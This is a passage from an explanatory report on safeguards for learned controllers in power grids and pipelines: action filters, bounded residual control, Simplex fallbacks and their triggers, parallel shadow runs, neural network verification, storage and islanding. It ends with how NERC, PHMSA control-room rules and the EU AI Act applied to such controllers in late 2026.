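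Designers also have to decide what the filter does when no action meets the limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) penalizes a violation instead of forbidding it, so the filter always produces an answer. In the two-plant example, it might remove only 8 of the 10 excess megawatts. The filter permits a larger violation when the neural networks that estimate the danger differ more in their estimates, which is also when those estimates are least reliable.

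A neural network may also come to depend on its filter. *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks* (2025), which concerns power grids, warns that a network trained only behind a filter may never learn the limits, because the filter corrects all its mistakes. The network would then be unprepared to operate safely if the filter failed. The paper proposes gradually reducing the filter's role during training.

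### Bounds on how much a controller can move

Engineers can also restrict a controller's range from the start. *Wide-Area Feedback Control for Renewables-Heavy Power Systems* (2025) scales a neural network's output so that voltage settings change by at most 5 percent and power settings by at most 10 percent. Whether such limits are narrow enough depends on the grid. On a 400-kilovolt network, 5 percent is 20 kilovolts, four times the largest margin that Spain's voltage rules left in 2025.

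Some designs keep a conventional controller in charge and let the learned one make a small correction. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) does this for storage that smooths the changing power use of data centers:

command = rule-based command + correction, where the correction stays within a fixed limit

If the rule-based controller orders 40 megawatts from a battery and the neural network can change that by at most 5, the network can choose anything from 35 to 45. A bad sensor reading may send it to the wrong end of that range but no further. *Degradation-Aware Pumping Control of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to a plant that stores energy by pumping water uphill. It notes that other learned controllers perform well on average but cannot guarantee that a plant will follow its dispatch orders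 in the worst case.

A bound prevents the controller from making a large correction when the grid needs one. Bounds on individual devices can still allow a large combined error. If 100 batteries with the same software are each wrong by 5 megawatts in the same direction, the combined error is 500 megawatts. A bound in megawatts doesn't work for line switching, because a breaker is either open or closed. A topology agent can instead be limited to a short list of approved actions.

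Limiting how fast a controller can change a plant's output may help operators more than limiting the size of the change. A battery plant limited to 10 megawatts a minute needs ten minutes to move 100 megawatts from its correct output, so an operator has time to notice. The limit loosens the coupling in dispatch, but it would make a battery almost useless for steadying the frequency in the first seconds after a failure.

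### Fallback controllers and their triggers

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), a robotics paper, describes the standard way to combine a learned controller with a fallback. The design has a high-performance controller, a simpler one that engineers can verify, and a decision module that switches between them. The module can return control to the high-performance controller once the system is safe and stable.

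The simplest trigger is a threshold on a measurement, but it has to leave the fallback enough time to act. If the load on a line is rising by 2 percent of its limit every minute and the fallback is redispatch, which takes ten minutes, control has to switch to the fallback by 80 percent. Many contest agents do nothing until 95 percent, which would be too late here. Switching at 80 percent leaves part of the line's capacity unused.

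In *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), a conventional optimal power flow program takes over from the agent when an uncertainty score passes a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers collect test cases in which the agent did much worse than a reference policy, then choose a value that catches a set share of them. If they allowed 5 percent of 200 such cases to be missed, the threshold would catch 190. This method limits missed dangers in the test cases, but not false alarms. The miss rate may also exceed 5 percent in conditions that the test cases do not represent.

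*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that missed alarms let hazardous operation continue, while false alarms cause needless shutdowns or lead operators to ignore the warnings. The paper also tested a new way to recognize unfamiliar conditions, but a simpler version detected them sooner and, on one of the main measures, more accurately.

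A fallback that shares software with the main controller may fail along with it, as FirstEnergy's backup server did in 2003. According to *GURU* (2026), the nuclear industry's experience with digital controls suggests that simultaneous failures come mainly from faults shared by identical copies. The established defense is to use different designs, which cost more to build and maintain.

People also have to practice using the fallback. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) proposes a fallback for power networks that returns to conventional dispatch under the N-1 rule and rotates any power cuts among customers, with exemptions for clinics and elevators. It calls for drills and simulations before anyone relies on the fallback. PHMSA found this kind of preparation lacking in Colonial's manual restart.

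Fallbacks can also cause trouble when many devices use them at once. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) points out that giving every controller its own safeguard leaves the harder problem of how the controllers affect one another. If the fallbacks in many batteries stopped their output at the same grid frequency, they would repeat the mistake in Germany's 50.2-hertz rule.

### Running in parallel without authority

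Before putting a learned controller into service, a utility can run it alongside the existing one, giving it real measurements but no ability to act. Marchesini and colleagues recommend this stage for their topology agents. It takes staff time and delays any savings, but it lets operators learn how the controller behaves without putting the grid at risk.

Ordinary days, however, provide little evidence of how a controller handles rare events. A controller that decides every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year, but the grid may have only four serious disturbances in that time. If the controller chooses correctly in all four, its true failure rate in such disturbances could still be as high as 53 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that limit to 10 percent would take 29 disturbances without a mistake, or about seven years at four a year.

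Engineers can also test the new controller on recordings of past disturbances. But neither a recording nor a parallel run can show how traders and other controllers would react to the new controller's commands, because those commands were never sent. Testing those reactions requires either simulating them or running a live trial within narrow limits.

### Verifying small neural networks

Formal verification, unlike testing, covers every condition within a stated range. For one neural network that sets the output of power plants on a 118-bus grid, Giraud and colleagues found no plant outside its power limits in 5,000 test cases. Their verified bound still allowed a violation of up to 606 megawatts, on a grid with 4,242 megawatts of demand. Special training reduced the bound to 114 megawatts.

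To find a bound, the verifier tries to prove that no violation exceeds a given threshold. The search moves to a lower threshold if the proof succeeds, and to a higher one if the verifier finds a counterexample or runs out of time. The researchers allowed 100 seconds for the smaller grids and 300 for the larger ones, so the bound depends partly on the time limit.

Ordinary training of a neural network that predicted voltages on the 793-bus grid gave a bound of 382,000 megawatts. That is about 29 times the grid's entire demand, so the bound is useless to an engineer. Special training reduced it to 466 megawatts but took 28 hours instead of 20. These networks are small by current standards, with three hidden layers of 75 to 250 units each.

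For the networks that choose power plant settings, the bounds shrank almost to zero as Giraud and colleagues narrowed the range of demand. A utility could therefore verify a controller for a narrow range of demand and switch to a fallback outside it. Giraud and colleagues also point out that software can easily reduce a plant setting that is too high, whereas line flows and voltages depend on conditions across the whole grid. Guarantees matter more for line flows and voltages, but the researchers could not verify those for these networks because a separate program calculates them.

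*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to apply the same verifier to a controller together with the system it controls. The verifier can check which states the two could reach, or whether they meet a Lyapunov condition like the one for frequency control. Either result may not hold for the real system if the model of that system is inaccurate.

### Storage and planned islanding

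Storage and planned islanding come closest to the decoupling that Dulac and colleagues recommend, because they limit the effects of an error whatever its source. Dulac and colleagues attribute the safety of air traffic control to a similar design. Planners divide the airspace into sectors with carefully limited handovers, and the distance between aircraft gives controllers time to correct a mistake.

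Batteries give grid operators some of that time, provided the charge is suitably spread among them. If ten batteries can each supply 10 megawatts and five are empty, the group can supply only 50 megawatts, even if the other five are full. *Quantification and Regulation of Energy Reserves for Distributed Frequency and Voltage Control* (2026) describes a conventional method that evens out the reserves on a small grid. In simulations, it did this while keeping the frequency under control when load increased by 500 kilowatts. For reactive power, the method had to compromise between equal reserves and voltage control.

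In planned islanding, operators separate a region from the rest of the grid so that a failure on one side cannot spread to the other. They have to balance the region's supply and demand first. Suppose its generators supply 700 megawatts, it imports another 300, and its inertia constant is 4 seconds. If operators opened the border lines without balancing the region, the frequency would fall from 50 to 49 hertz in less than 0.4 seconds. To prevent this, they would need 300 megawatts of fast batteries or have to cut off that much load beforehand.

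Islanding loosens the coupling between regions but tightens it within each one, because a small grid has less inertia and fewer plants to make up for the loss of one. The regions also lose the cheaper power and shared reserves that the connections provide.

### The rules in December 2026

These safeguards are largely voluntary. Most current rules for grids and pipelines regulate the company and its results, whatever kind of software it uses.

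| Where the learned controller works | Rules specific to AI | General rules |
|---|---|---|
| US high-voltage grid | No binding federal rules | NERC's reliability standards |
| US local networks and customers' batteries | No binding federal rules | Mainly state rules and connection agreements |
| US gas and oil pipelines | No binding federal rules | PHMSA's safety rules, including those for control rooms |
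| EU electricity and gas supply | High-risk obligations from December 2, 2027, for some systems | EU and national rules for network operators |

NERC's standards are mandatory for the companies that run the American high-voltage grid. For example, operators have to assess the grid's condition at least every 30 minutes and need a monitor that warns them if their alarm software stops, which FirstEnergy lacked in 2003. The standards also apply to utilities that use learned controllers, but they do not specifically require these utilities to filter a controller's commands, verify its neural network or run the controller in parallel before relying on it.

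NERC's guidance on AI in real-time operations is advisory. So are the federal cybersecurity agency's four principles for AI in industrial control, which Wills summarizes for the power industry in *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants*. New York's audit of utilities is mandatory, but it collects information and does not itself limit what a controller may do.

### Pipeline control rooms

According to PHMSA's *Control Room Management Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2018), federal rule 49 CFR 192.631 covers gas pipelines, and 49 CFR 195.446 covers pipelines for hazardous liquids such as oil and gasoline. PHMSA's *Control Room Management Remaining Items of Concern* shows that the two rules have the same ten headings. In both, a "controller" is a person. The liquids rule, for example, requires shifts that leave controllers time for eight hours of continuous sleep.

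The liquids rule still affects learned software indirectly. According to eCFR's *§ 195.446 Control room management*, a company must do the following, among other things:

- Test its communication plan for manual operation, and any backup SCADA system, every calendar year and at least every 15 months.
- Identify each month any safety-related measuring points that gave false alarms, had their alarms switched off, or kept manually entered values for too long.
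- Train controllers to handle abnormal conditions that are likely to occur together or in sequence.
- Involve control-room staff in planning physical changes to the pipeline.

A learned leak detector that raised dozens of false alarms a year would therefore show up in the monthly reviews. The training requirement comes close to addressing Perrow's main concern because it covers combinations of failures, but only the likely ones.

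The change requirement has a gap as well, because retraining a neural network can alter how a pipeline runs without physically changing it. The rule also incorporates an industry standard on managing change, which may cover some software updates, but the rule does not expressly require a company to test a retrained controller before using it.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the only one of these laws written for AI. It classes AI used as a "safety component" in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water as high-risk, which brings obligations such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The obligations for these systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment that entered into force on July 27 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

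Many learned controllers may not fall under these obligations. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system is covered only if it directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm and a government has designated its user a "critical entity". Software that only improves efficiency or cost does not count. A battery controller that prevents equipment damage might qualify, but a dispatch program that reduces fuel costs probably would not, even though its mistakes could overload power lines.

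The draft examples are hard to apply consistently. McCann FitzGerald's list of high-risk systems includes one that detects anomalies in grid data to monitor critical functions such as stability. But the European Commission also describes an anomaly detector whose results an operator checks, and concludes that it has no direct safety function. The main difference seems to be that an operator makes the decision in the second case, yet an operator under time pressure may accept the software's results without checking them.

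Another example is a program that forecasts grid imbalances, for instance every 15 minutes. The Commission accepts that forecast errors could lead to poor dispatch and affect the grid's stability, but does not classify the program as high-risk because the link to harm is indirect. This reasonably keeps the law from covering every forecast, but it also leaves out the interactions Perrow worried about most, in which an error passes through several parts that each seem harmless.

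The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the AI Act. Switzerland is not in the EU, so the Act would apply to Swissgrid's autopilot only in special cases, such as when someone uses its output in the EU.

A company in the EU can also avoid the obligations by installing its controller early. According to McCann FitzGerald, a high-risk system in use before December 2, 2027 is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A grid operator may retrain its controller every few months as plants and lines change, and it would lose the exemption if regulators treated retraining as a significant design change.
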